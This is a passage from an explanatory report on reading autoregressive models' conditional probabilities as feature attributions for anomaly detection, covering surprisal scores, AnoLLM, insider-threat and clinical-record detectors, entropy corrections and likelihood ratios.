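# Intrinsic and post-hoc feature attribution in autoregressive models

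## Autoregressive models and feature attribution: the basic ideas

An autoregressive model assigns a probability to a piece of data one element at a time, with each element's probability depending on the elements before it. Most of the language models behind chatbots work this way, predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers have also built autoregressive models of images and tables. Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a model computes by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

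Attribution usually requires a separate procedure run on the model after training. But an autoregressive model already computes a score for how improbable each element is given the ones before it. Whether these scores work as an explanation depends a good deal on what needs explaining.

### The chain rule of probability

Every autoregressive model rests on the chain rule of probability. Write a record x as a list of features x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Then

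p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the probability of the first value on its own, the second is the probability of the second value once the first is known, and so on to the end. The rule is exact, and it does not assume that the features are independent. Papamakarios (2019), in *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference*, points out that it applies to any joint density. The approximation comes from the model, which has to learn from examples what each factor should be.

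The first example is a row in a table that records a card payment, with both the payment and its figures invented. A bank's model processes the values in the order merchant, country, time of day, amount. The merchant is a petrol station, which has probability 0.10. The country is the cardholder's own, which has probability 0.95 given the merchant. The time is mid-morning, which has probability 0.20 given the merchant and country. The amount is between €900 and €1,000, which has probability 0.0005 given the other three values. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the payment a probability of 0.0000095.

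*Supervised Anomaly Detection based on Deep Autoregressive Density Estimators* (2019) applies this kind of model to real tables. Its network takes in a whole row and outputs all the conditional probabilities. Masks on the network's weights remove connections so that the estimate for each feature depends only on earlier features. The network therefore produces both the row's score and its individual factors in a single pass.

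Images have no natural first element, so the designers have to pick an ordering. A common choice is row by row from the top left, as van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu did in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). Within each pixel, their model predicts red first, then green given red, then blue given both, and each prediction is a distribution over 256 brightness levels. A 32 by 32 colour image becomes 3,072 conditional probabilities. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) uses the same ordering in a convolutional network, with masks that hide the pixels after the current one. The available context grows from nothing at the top-left pixel to the rest of the picture at the bottom-right.

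The words in a sentence already have an order. The probability of "The judges upheld the conviction" is the probability that the sentence starts with "The", times the probability of "judges" after "The", times that of "upheld" after "The judges", and so on. If the model is answering a request or summarising a document, that text comes first and every factor also depends on it.

The chain rule holds for any ordering of the features. Four features can be ordered in 24 ways, and under the true distribution all 24 products equal the same joint probability, though their factors differ.

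### Surprisal

The surprisal of a value is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, in units called nats. A value that was certain has a surprisal of zero, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69 nats, and every tenfold drop in probability adds another 2.3. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the chain rule turns into an addition:

−ln p(x) = −ln p(x₁) − ln p(x₂ | x₁) − … − ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

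For the invented payment the sum looks like this.

| Feature | Value | Probability given the rows above | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | petrol station | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Country | cardholder's own | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Time | mid-morning | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Amount | €900–1,000 | 0.0005 | 7.60 |
| Whole payment | | 0.0000095 | 11.56 |

The amount accounts for about two thirds of the total. A feature's surprisal is a *conditional score* when someone reads it as that feature's share of the record's improbability.

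Logarithms are also practical, because the product of 3,072 probabilities is often too small for a computer to store as an ordinary number, while the sum of their logarithms is easy to store. Training uses the same sum. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard loss for an autoregressive language model as the negative log-probability of each token, averaged over the text, which is the average surprisal. Training therefore reduces the same quantity that people later read as an explanation.

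Papamakarios relates surprisal to data compression. With logarithms to base 2, the surprisal of a value is the number of bits that an ideal compressor would use to encode it. The model does little to help encode a feature with high surprisal.

For a continuous feature, such as a temperature or an exact sum of money, the model outputs a probability density, meaning probability per unit of measurement. A density can be greater than one, so its negative logarithm can be negative, and both depend on the units. If the bank records amounts in cents instead of euros, the density shrinks by a factor of 100 and the score for the amount rises by 4.6 nats on every payment, though the payments are the same. Papamakarios's formula for information content deals with this by adding a term for the precision of the measurement. Without that term, it is safe to compare scores for the same feature across records,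 but not scores for an amount and a merchant type within one record.

### Attributions, target scores and baselines

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines a feature attribution as a list of numbers, one for each input feature, that divides the credit or blame for a single prediction among the features. Before computing the list, one has to choose the single number it should explain, called the *target score*. For a classifier, this is normally the logit of the chosen class, the raw score before the model converts its scores into probabilities. For an autoregressive model, there are several options, including the log-likelihood of a whole record (the logarithm of its probability) and the logit of one token.

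Most methods also need a *baseline*, a reference input that represents the features being absent or neutral. It might be all zeros, the average of the data or, for images, a blurred copy of the input. The attributions then account for the difference between the target scores on the actual input and on the baseline. A method satisfies *completeness* if its attributions add up exactly to that difference, or to the target score itself when there is no baseline.

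Completeness determines the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey show this with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point where both inputs equal 1. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, gives each feature one half when the baseline is (0, 0). When the baseline is (1, 0), it gives the first feature zero and the second one, because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Both attributions satisfy completeness, and each is correct for the baseline it uses.

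These choices matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that ran six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

Conditional scores are complete because the logarithm turns a product of conditional probabilities into a sum, so the scores add up to the surprisal of the record. They require no baseline, but they do require an ordering of the features, which is a similar kind of choice.

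Gradient methods are another common family. They differentiate the target score with respect to each input feature, and a feature gets a large attribution if a small change in it would change the score a lot.

A perturbation method alters or removes part of the input, for example by covering a patch of an image (occlusion), and measures how much the target score changes. It works without access to the model's internals but requires a rule for replacing whatever it removes.

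### Two senses of "intrinsic"

Writers on interpretability contrast "intrinsic" explanations with "post-hoc" ones, but they do not all mean the same thing by "intrinsic". Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, acknowledge that the terminology is not standard. They use "intrinsic" for models that are interpretable by design and "post-hoc" for methods that explain a model after it is trained.

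Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*. An intrinsic model, such as a decision tree or a linear regression, has the explanation built into its architecture. Post-hoc methods produce an explanation later, for a model built without regard to explanation. Their standard example is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the input.

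In this first sense, "intrinsic" describes a kind of model, which is still its usual meaning in work on language models. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) count a model as intrinsically interpretable only if its interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them has a direct effect on the output. A recent example is Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs that passes its predictions through a layer of human-readable concepts. Guide Labs reports that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

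The second sense describes a quantity. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) calls an explanation "self-explaining" if it uses information that the model emits while making its prediction, and post-hoc if it requires an additional operation afterwards. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) applies the same distinction to text generation.

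Papers on anomaly detection now often use "intrinsic" for explanations that come from the detector itself. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) applies the word to feature scores taken directly from its detector's output. It contrasts them with LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around one input, and SHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution over all orders in which the features can be added. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) calls its explanations intrinsic because they reuse the scores the detector relies on.

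An ordinary autoregressive transformer (the network design behind most language models) is not intrinsic in the first sense, because nobody designed it to be understandable. But its conditional scores are intrinsic in the second sense, because it has to compute every conditional probability to get the probability of a record. Most of what follows relies on the second sense, so "intrinsic attribution" will mean an attribution read from quantities the model computes anyway.

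The distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc attribution is not perfectly sharp. Danilevsky and colleagues list gradient saliency under both, depending on the paper that uses it. In this report, gradients count as post-hoc because the model can produce its output without them.

Neither sense guarantees that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model does. Madsen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with attention, the weights a network uses to combine its internal representations. The weighted sum is easy to read, but its inputs come from an opaque network that may already have mixed information from different words, so a high weight at one position doesn't necessarily mean that the word there was important. Conditional scores are similar in that their sum is transparent but each term comes from a black box.

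### Two questions that are easy to confuse

A user of an autoregressive model may want to know which feature made a whole record improbable, which is the usual question in anomaly detection. The score to explain is the record's log-likelihood, and the conditional scores could directly serve as the feature attributions.

In the invented payment, they point to the amount. A payment of €950 is not odd in itself, and the model might have given it a surprisal of 2 or 3 nats at a travel agency, but it is very strange at a petrol station. *uLEAD-TabPFN* (2026), which describes a detector for tabular data, likewise explains that a feature can look anomalous in its scores because it breaks the learned dependencies on the other features, regardless of its value in isolation.

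A person may also want to know which earlier inputs produced one particular prediction. Suppose a language model summarises a news report in which a court upheld a conviction, and it writes "The judges upheld the appeal". The last word is wrong, and an editor wants to find out where it came from. The target score is now that token's logit or log-probability, and the features are the words of the report and the generated prefix, "The judges upheld the". The model may have relied on the report's many mentions of an appeal, or "upheld the" may have been enough by itself.

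If the model gave "appeal" a probability of 0.4, the word's surprisal is 0.92 nats, so the mistake was quite likely under the model. But surprisal is a single number for the whole word and doesn't show how much each earlier word contributed to the prediction. Measuring those contributions normally takes a gradient or perturbation method, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) classifies most explanation techniques for these models as post-hoc.

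Both questions can arise over the same record. After seeing 7.60 nats next to the amount, the bank's investigator will naturally ask whether the merchant, the country or the time of day made it so improbable. A human reader guesses the petrol station at once. The table of surprisals does not contain that answer, because the 2.30 nats beside "petrol station" measure how unusual it was to pay at one, not how much that affected the probability of the amount.

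## Reading conditional probabilities as scores for individual features

In symbols, the conditional score of the i-th feature in a record is

sᵢ = −ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

and the scores add up to the record's surprisal, −ln p(x), with nothing left over.

Suppose a record has three columns, and the model gives their values the conditional probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.001. The scores are 0.69, 1.61 and 6.91 nats, which add up to 9.21. Multiplying the probabilities first gives 0.0001, whose negative logarithm is also 9.21. The third column accounts for three quarters of the total. If it held a more ordinary value with probability 0.5, the record's surprisal would be 3.00 nats.

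That last calculation is easy only because the third column comes at the end. Replacing the first value would change not only its own score but also the probabilities of the second and third values, because they are conditioned on it. So a conditional score measures how improbable a value was at its place in the ordering, not how far the record's surprisal would fall if someone corrected the value.

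The scores of consecutive features also add up to the joint surprisal of their values, given everything before them. For example, the first two columns' scores sum to 2.30 nats, the surprisal of that pair of values. Adding the first and third scores gives those columns' share of the total, but not the surprisal of the two values on their own, because the third score also depends on the second value.

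### Networks that produce the conditionals

A record with n features needs n conditional distributions, and training a separate model for each would be wasteful. NADE (the neural autoregressive distribution estimator, 2011) uses one network with shared weights, which processes the features in order and updates its hidden layer after each value. MADE (the masked autoencoder for distribution estimation, 2015) is the masked network from the previous section. It adds masks to an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, so that no output can copy the feature it has to predict.

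For each column, the network outputs the parameters of a distribution. *Supervised Anomaly Detection based on Deep Autoregressive Density Estimators*, which uses MADE, models a continuous column as a mixture of bell curves whose weights, centres and widths depend on the earlier columns. A yes/no column gets a single probability. The score is the distribution evaluated at the column's actual value.

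The same paper also adds a term to the usual training, which raises the likelihood of normal rows. The new term rewards the model for giving normal rows a higher likelihood than known anomalies. Each training set includes only three labelled anomalies, and the paper reports better detection on average over 16 datasets. The scores still add up exactly, but a column may now score highly because its value resembles a known anomaly, and not only because the value is rare among normal rows.

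Language models can produce the same kind of scores from text-like data such as system logs. *Recurrent Neural Network Attention Mechanisms for Interpretable System Log Anomaly Detection* (2018) trains recurrent language models on log lines and uses each line's negative log-likelihood, a sum over its tokens, as its anomaly score. In one version, each field is a single token, so each term in the sum belongs to one field. Another version splits the line into characters, which handles unseen words better. A field's score is then the sum of the terms for its characters.

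### AnoLLM, a language model for table rows

*AnoLLM* (Tsai, Teng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a small pretrained language model on normal table rows written as text, then scores new rows by their surprisal.

Each column becomes a phrase of the form "name is value", with commas between the phrases. The petrol station payment from the previous section might begin "merchant is petrol station, country is France". A missing value becomes the word "Unknown", and columns without names get letters of the alphabet.

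Numeric columns need more preparation. AnoLLM subtracts the column's mean, divides by its standard deviation and rounds to one decimal place. If payments average €60 with a standard deviation of €110, a payment of €950 becomes 8.1. Rounding keeps the numbers short and turns a continuous column into a list of categories, which have probabilities rather than densities. This avoids the problem that the logarithm of a density depends on the units. Recording the amounts in cents would still give 8.1.

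The width of the categories still affects the scores, as Papamakarios's precision term would suggest. In a column that follows a bell curve and is independent of the other columns, the most common rounded value has a probability of about 0.04 and scores 3.2 nats, while a value three standard deviations from the mean scores 7.7. Rounding to whole standard deviations would cut the score of the most common value to about 1 nat. A finely divided column therefore adds a few nats to every row, even normal ones.

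Columns have no natural order, so AnoLLM shuffles them at every training step. The model learns to predict any column from whichever others happen to come first. (Training and testing in the original column order instead made detection much worse on average.)

AnoLLM scores a column by adding up the surprisals of the tokens in its value. Suppose "petrol station" takes two tokens, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5. Their surprisals are 1.61 and 0.69 nats, and the sum, 2.30, is the surprisal of a merchant type with probability 0.10. Tsai and colleagues prove that for an ideally trained model the product of the token probabilities equals the true probability of the category, however many tokens its name has, so a long name does not by itself raise the score.

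A long free-text entry, such as a job description, has more total surprisal than a short one, so AnoLLM divides each text column's score by the number of tokens in the column. The column scores then add up to AnoLLM's anomaly score, but this total is no longer the row's surprisal.

The column names are tokens too. When four columns are shuffled, even a perfect model cannot predict the order of their names, so the names add ln 24, or 3.18 nats, to the score of every row. This constant does not affect how the rows rank, and AnoLLM leaves it in when a table has only numbers and categories. Anyone who wants to read the scores column by column should leave the names out, as AnoLLM does for tables with text.

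AnoLLM scores each row in 21 random column orders, the same 21 for every row, and averages the totals. Tsai and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off after about ten orders, roughly 0.8% above the result for a single order. Averaging each column's 21 scores gives one score per column, and these add up to the row's average total.

### What the detection results measure

Tsai and colleagues report their results as AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal row. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On six datasets with mixed column types, AnoLLM averaged 0.803 with a model of 135 million parameters and 0.810 with one of 360 million. The best of the twelve other detectors averaged 0.746.

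AnoLLM's scores varied a lot between datasets. It did especially well on text, where the smaller model scored 0.766 on newsgroup posts, compared with 0.671 for the best competitor. On e-commerce fraud it scored a perfect 1, as did seven of the other detectors. On vehicle insurance fraud, the smaller model scored only 0.569 and the larger 0.555, not much better than guessing. Across 30 other datasets, nearly all numerical, the smaller model averaged 0.884, about level with the best existing methods.

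The rounding rule made a clear difference on those 30 datasets. Using raw numbers lowered the average to 0.800, and replacing each number with its decile (the tenth of the data it falls in) lowered it to 0.752. Deciles probably do badly because the top tenth groups extreme values with moderately high ones.

All of these figures measure how well the scores detect anomalous rows, not whether they identify the right column. The labels mark whole rows as normal or anomalous, and AUC-ROC depends only on the row totals. If the first and last scores in the record with 0.69, 1.61 and 6.91 nats were swapped, the highest score would move from the third column to the first. The total would still be 9.21 nats, so the row would keep its rank and the AUC-ROC would not change. In principle, a detector could find every anomaly and give the wrong column the highest score each time. Testing the attribution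 would require data in which someone has marked or deliberately altered particular values.

### Explaining alerts from system logs

Splitting an anomaly score by feature to help a human analyst goes back at least to *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (Tuor, Kaplan et al., 2017). The paper describes a detector for insider threats, such as employees who leak data or sabotage systems. For each employee and each day, the detector counts 408 kinds of activity, such as copying files from removable drives in the afternoon, and adds six attributes, such as role and department. In its main form, a neural network uses past activity to predict the next day's values. The anomaly score is the negative log probability of what the employee actually did.

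The score splits into one term per feature, so the system could show an analyst that it flagged a day mainly because of an unusual number of night-time emails with attachments to uncommon recipients. The model is autoregressive across days but not within a day, because it treats a day's features as independent given the past to keep the computation simple. The order of features within a day therefore makes no difference, but the model can miss unusual combinations, such as a late login and a large file transfer on the same day by someone who normally does only one or the other.

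Tuor and colleagues tested their models on CERT, a simulated set of workplace logs with scripted insider attacks. Their best model gave the malicious events anomaly scores in the 95.53rd percentile on average. They suggest that breaking the scores down by feature may make analysts faster and more accurate, but the detection result does not test that.

Recent detectors convert each day of activity to text and fine-tune a large language model on it. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examines detectors of this kind, also on CERT data. The anomaly score is the average surprisal per token over the day's text. Some tokens describe the worker and the calendar (the profile), and the rest describe what the worker did (the behaviour). The score is exactly the average of the profile's and the behaviour's average surprisals, weighted by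 their numbers of tokens.

Angdembay ranked the days using all the tokens and then each part separately. One measure compares an insider's attack days with any worker's normal days, and the other compares them only with that insider's normal days.

| Tokens in the score | AUC-ROC against any worker's normal days | AUC-ROC against the insider's own normal days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.663 | 0.684 |
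| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behaviour only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

The profile tokens were almost useless for finding attacks, and dropping them from the score improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders. The exact split was useful in practice because it showed that part of the score reflected who the worker was. This result is better evidence for the breakdown than a single detection figure, but it only validates dividing the tokens into two large groups, not the score of any one field.

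Dropping the profile tokens from the sum does not remove their influence on the score. When Angdembay gave a day another worker's profile and left the behaviour unchanged, the fine-tuned model's surprisal at the behaviour tokens went up, so the model was still using the profile to predict the behaviour. A high score on a file transfer can therefore depend partly on the job title at the top of the text, and this dependence is not visible in the scores. Angdembay likewise distinguishes finding the text that the model predicted badly from identifying the information it used. The study used no analysts, so it does not show whether people make better decisions with such scores.

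### Highlighting events in health records

Hospital records suit conditional scores because they are already in chronological order. Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying surprise in clinical care*, trained a language model from scratch on records from a Boston hospital. Each stay becomes a sequence of tokens that starts with the patient's details and continues through test results, vital signs, medication and assessments until discharge. A laboratory result takes two tokens, one for the type of test and one for the decile of the result. Tokens that arrive at the same time form an event, and the event's score is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

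Burkhart and colleagues present three patient timelines with the surprising tokens highlighted. Some are measurements directly relevant to the patient's condition, such as carbon dioxide in the blood. Another is a delirium assessment that staff carried out after recording a low score for alertness. Others are implausible scores on a scale for the risk of pressure sores, which may be worth checking.

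According to Burkhart and colleagues, a high score can mean that a clinician departed from usual practice, that the patient's condition changed unexpectedly, or that the data contain an error. The score alone is not enough to tell which. Looking separately at the two tokens of a laboratory result helps somewhat. The first token's surprisal measures how unexpected it was for that test to appear at that point, and the second token's surprisal measures how unexpected the result was.

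Because values are grouped into deciles, a dangerously high potassium level and one that barely reaches the top tenth become the same token, so they get the same score in the same context. The model can still flag a value within the normal range if it is unusual for that patient, which a fixed alarm threshold would miss.

To test whether surprising events matter, Burkhart and colleagues took the first 24 hours of records for patients who went into intensive care during that time. They removed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the events, either the most surprising, the least surprising or a random selection. They trained classifiers on the language model's internal representation of the remaining events to predict death in hospital and stays of a week or more. They report that removing the most surprising events made the predictions worse, while removing some of the least surprising ones did not.

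This result is evidence that high-scoring events carry information about how patients will fare, and it supports using the scores to decide which parts of a long record to show first. It is weaker evidence about any single highlight, because the test removed many events at once. The test also did not measure whether doctors notice more or make fewer mistakes with a highlighted record.

### What the scores offer

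Conditional scores take no extra computation once the detector has scored the record. A perturbation method that removes one feature at a time has to score the record again for each feature. For AnoLLM on the 32 columns of the vehicle insurance data, that would mean 672 passes through the language model for every claim, on top of the original 21.

The original passes can still require a lot of computation. In *LLM as Detector*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) criticise AnoLLM for its heavy computation and for having to run a language model on every row. They instead have a language model write a scoring program from a summary of the normal data, and the program then scores the rows without calling the model.

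Conditional scores also require no baseline. Measuring the effect of "petrol station" by replacing it requires choosing a replacement, and no merchant is a neutral choice. The conditional probabilities of all possible merchants add up to one, so the score already reflects how likely the actual merchant is relative to the alternatives.

An autoregressive model's feature scores have the advantage of adding up exactly to the record's surprisal, whereas the scores may not add up when a detector predicts each feature from all the others. *uLEAD-TabPFN* takes roughly the latter approach with compressed combinations of the columns, then uses the weights of a linear encoder to trace deviations back to the original columns. *ADALog* (2025) hides tokens in a log line, predicts them from the visible text, and displays the probabilities as a heatmap.

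Scoring each feature by its surprisal given all the others is good at catching broken relationships between features, but it can miss a rare value that can be predicted from the other features. Suppose a table lists both country and currency, each of which determines the other, and a payment comes from a country with probability 0.01. An autoregressive model that predicts the country first assigns 4.61 nats to the country and zero to the currency, which add up to the surprisal of the pair. A detector that predicts each column from the other assigns zero to both.

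## Separating unusual values from values that are always hard to predict

Suppose a factory's log gives every job a random six-digit number and records the machine's status as "ok" or "fault". Each job number has a probability of one in a million, so its surprisal is always 13.8 nats. If one job in 1,000 has a fault, a fault has a surprisal of only 6.9 nats. Ranking the columns by raw surprisal therefore puts the job number first in every record, even when the status is "fault".

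The job number adds the same amount to every record's total and does not change which records the detector flags, so good detection results do not rule out the problem.

One solution is to remove such columns by hand, as Tsai and colleagues did with the device ID in their e-commerce fraud data. But this doesn't work for a column that is only partly random, such as a reference number that starts with a meaningful branch code.

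### Subtracting the expected surprisal

A more general solution is to subtract the surprisal that the model expects for the column. This is the column's conditional entropy, given the earlier values in the record:

Hᵢ = −Σᵥ p(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ln p(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over every value v that the column could take, and the corrected score is sᵢ − Hᵢ. Every job number has a surprisal of 13.8 nats, so the expected surprisal is also 13.8 and the corrected score is zero. For the status column, the expected surprisal is 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 6.91, or about 0.008 nats. A fault therefore scores 6.90, while "ok" scores just below zero because its surprisal is slightly lower than the column's expected surprisal.

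Subtracting the expected surprisal also removes the effect of units, because switching from euros to cents raises an amount's surprisal and expected surprisal equally. It helps with AnoLLM's rounded numbers too. A bell-shaped column rounded to tenths of a standard deviation has an expected surprisal of 3.7 nats. Subtracting this lowers the score of the most common value from 3.2 to −0.5, and the score of a value three standard deviations from the mean from 7.7 to 4.0.

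The expected surprisal can change from record to record. For example, if prices vary more at travel agencies than at petrol stations, the expected surprisal of an amount is higher for a travel agency. A simpler version subtracts one fixed number per column, the average surprisal over normal records held out from training. This suits language models because a text column has too many possible values to list.

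Subtracting fixed averages lowers every record's total by the same amount, so the ranking of records stays the same. The corrected scores then add up to the difference between the record's surprisal and the average surprisal of normal records. The correction therefore introduces a baseline, which raw conditional scores do not need. If the expected surprisal depends on the earlier values, the subtracted total varies between records and their ranking may change.

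Neither version accounts for how much a column's surprisal normally varies. Suppose another column is empty in half of the records and otherwise holds a random six-digit voucher number. Its expected surprisal is 7.6 nats and a voucher number scores 14.5, so the corrected score is 6.9, the same as for a fault, even though half of all records have a voucher. Dividing the corrected score by the standard deviation of the column's surprisal separates the two cases, since the voucher's surprisal is only 1 standard deviation above its column's average and the fault's is about 32.

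In *Anomaly Detection with Variance Stabilized Density Estimation*, Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2023) deal with variation during training instead. Their autoregressive detector for tables maximises the likelihood of normal rows but adds a penalty if the log-likelihood varies a lot between them. The idea came from finding that the log-likelihood varied less among normal rows than among anomalies in 47 of 52 real datasets. On those datasets the detector had a mean AUC-ROC of 0.860, 0.012 higher than the next best method. The penalty applies to row totals and does not make the columns comparable, so a random job number, which adds no variance, would keep its 13.8 nats.

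### Text columns and length

Text columns have a similar problem, because a long text has more surprisals to add up. A job advert might have a description of 300 tokens that average 2.5 nats each, a title of 5 tokens that average 4 nats, and an employment type with probability 0.001. The raw scores are 750, 20 and 6.9 nats, so the description dominates even if the employment type is the only unusual value.

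When AnoLLM divides the two text scores by their token counts, the three scores become 2.5, 4.0 and 6.9, and the employment type comes first. Tsai and colleagues normalise each text column separately to stop the longest one from dominating. They do not normalise categories, since that would halve the score for "petrol station" just because the name takes two tokens.

The normalised scores for the advert add up to 13.4, which is AnoLLM's anomaly score, while the advert's surprisal is 776.9 nats. Multiplying each text score by its token count before adding recovers the surprisal. But the normalised total depends on how the table divides its text into columns. If the title and description were a single column, its score would be 770 ÷ 305, or 2.5, but as two columns they contribute 6.5. Their raw surprisals add up to 770 nats either way.

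Averaging also hides isolated surprises. If one word in the description scored 12 nats instead of 2.5, the column's score would rise by only 0.03, so an analyst who wanted to find that word would have to look at the individual tokens.

The entropy correction is still needed after length normalisation, because a column of part numbers may have a higher surprisal per token than a column of stock phrases in every normal row. A fair comparison would also require subtracting each column's usual surprisal per token.

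### Background models

Researchers found the opposite problem in image models, where the easily predicted parts outweighed everything else. Ren, Liu and colleagues (*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2019) trained PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and tested whether its likelihood could pick out handwritten digits from MNIST. The AUC-ROC was 0.089, far worse than guessing, because the model nearly always gave the digits a higher likelihood than the clothes.

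To find out why, Ren and colleagues mapped the log-probability of each of the 784 pixels. The black background dominated the maps for both datasets, and an image's likelihood correlated strongly (0.85) with its share of black pixels. The digits scored well largely because so much of each image was black background.

Subtracting a fixed average for each pixel would have left the AUC-ROC at 0.089, because it changes every image's total by the same amount.

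Ren and colleagues instead trained a second network, the background model, on copies of the training images in which they had replaced random pixels. Changing between 10% and 20% of the values worked well in most of their experiments. The noise breaks up the shape of a shirt but preserves general statistics such as the amount of black. The score for each pixel is

ln [ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) / p₀(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

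where p is the original model and p₀ is the background model. If both models predict a background pixel equally well, its score is zero. The pixel scores add up exactly to the log of the likelihood ratio for the whole image, and a low total suggests an outlier.

The same method worked on colour photographs and on DNA. For DNA, the background statistic was the proportion of the letters G and C, which affected a sequence's likelihood whether or not it came from a familiar group of bacteria.

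| Normal data | Outliers | AUC-ROC, likelihood | AUC-ROC, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| DNA of bacteria discovered before 2011 | DNA of bacteria discovered after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.755 |

These results used other outliers, such as greyscale photographs for the CIFAR-10 test, to choose the background model's settings. In the new pixel maps, the clothes and digits stood out instead of the background. This is weaker evidence than the detection results because it comes from looking at 16 images from each dataset, with no marked pixels for comparison.

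The ratio also works for the factory log. Suppose the background model learns from records in which one value in ten has changed at random. A random job number still has a probability of one in a million, so its log ratio is zero. The probability of a fault rises from 0.001 to about 0.10, which makes a fault 4.6 nats more surprising under the original model than under the background model.

### Later work on likelihood ratios

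*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objected that the background model has two settings to tune and that both models must capture the background equally well. If they don't, the background no longer cancels, and a pixel can get a high score because the two networks differ.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, gave a more general account of why likelihood fails. They start from a standard formula for a model's average log-likelihood on a dataset Q:

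average log-likelihood = −KL(Q ‖ model) − H(Q)

The KL divergence measures how far the data's distribution is from the model's, and the entropy H(Q) measures how varied the data are. Simple images have low entropy, so their average likelihood can be higher than that of the training images even if the model is perfect. When a likelihood ratio is averaged over the data, H(Q) appears in both terms and cancels.

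Entropy may not be the whole explanation. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that if the two datasets had no possible images in common, a perfect model would give the outliers zero probability. Real models give them some probability, which suggests that these models also fit the data imperfectly.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also criticise tests that check whether an input's likelihood is typical of normal data, because they account for the entropy of the normal data but not of the incoming data. Subtracting each column's expected surprisal has the same weakness. A broken sensor that keeps repeating its most common reading would score below zero every time.

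*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) tested the entropy account by adding random noise to the house-number images. It used normalising flows, another type of network that computes likelihoods, trained on photographs or on faces. With almost no noise, likelihood detected the house numbers poorly, but the AUC-ROC quickly approached 1 as the noise increased. This supports the idea that low entropy had raised the images' likelihood, although a working detector could not add noise only to the outliers.

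The background model has had mixed results elsewhere. *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to variational autoencoders, which generate an image from a compressed code instead of pixel by pixel. The ratio still separated clothes from digits, with an AUC-ROC of 0.961, but it scored only 0.298 for photographs and house numbers. With house numbers as the normal data instead of photographs, the ratio scored 0.979 and plain likelihood scored 0.999. Ren and colleagues' results may therefore depend on the type of model, and the correction can make a good detector slightly worse.

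Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use a language model before fine-tuning as the reference for its fine-tuned version. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on newsgroup posts and used single sentences from film reviews as outliers. Likelihood alone had an AUC-ROC of 0.008, while the likelihood ratio between the two models had 1.000. Length probably explains much of the 0.008, since a single sentence has fewer surprisals to add up than a newsgroup post. With full-length film reviews as outliers, likelihood scored 0.755 and the ratio again scored 1.000. However, these texts are fairly easy to tell apart, and an earlier method also scored 1.000 on the single sentences.

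Zhang and colleagues also describe these methods as approximations of the theoretically best test, which compares an input's probability under the outlier distribution with its probability under the normal one. Nobody knows the outlier distribution, so each method replaces it with a reference model, such as a model of noisy images or of general text. Using likelihood alone is equivalent to assuming that every possible input is equally probable as an outlier. For text, that means expecting outliers to look like random characters. Choosing a reference model therefore means assuming what anomalies look like, and the feature scores also depend on that assumption.

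### Weight of evidence

Sometimes the alternative is more specific. An engineer may want to know whether a log record comes from a machine that needs repair (class A) or one that is in good order (class B). The *weight of evidence* of a feature compares its probability in the two classes:

wᵢ = ln [ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, A) / p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, B) ]

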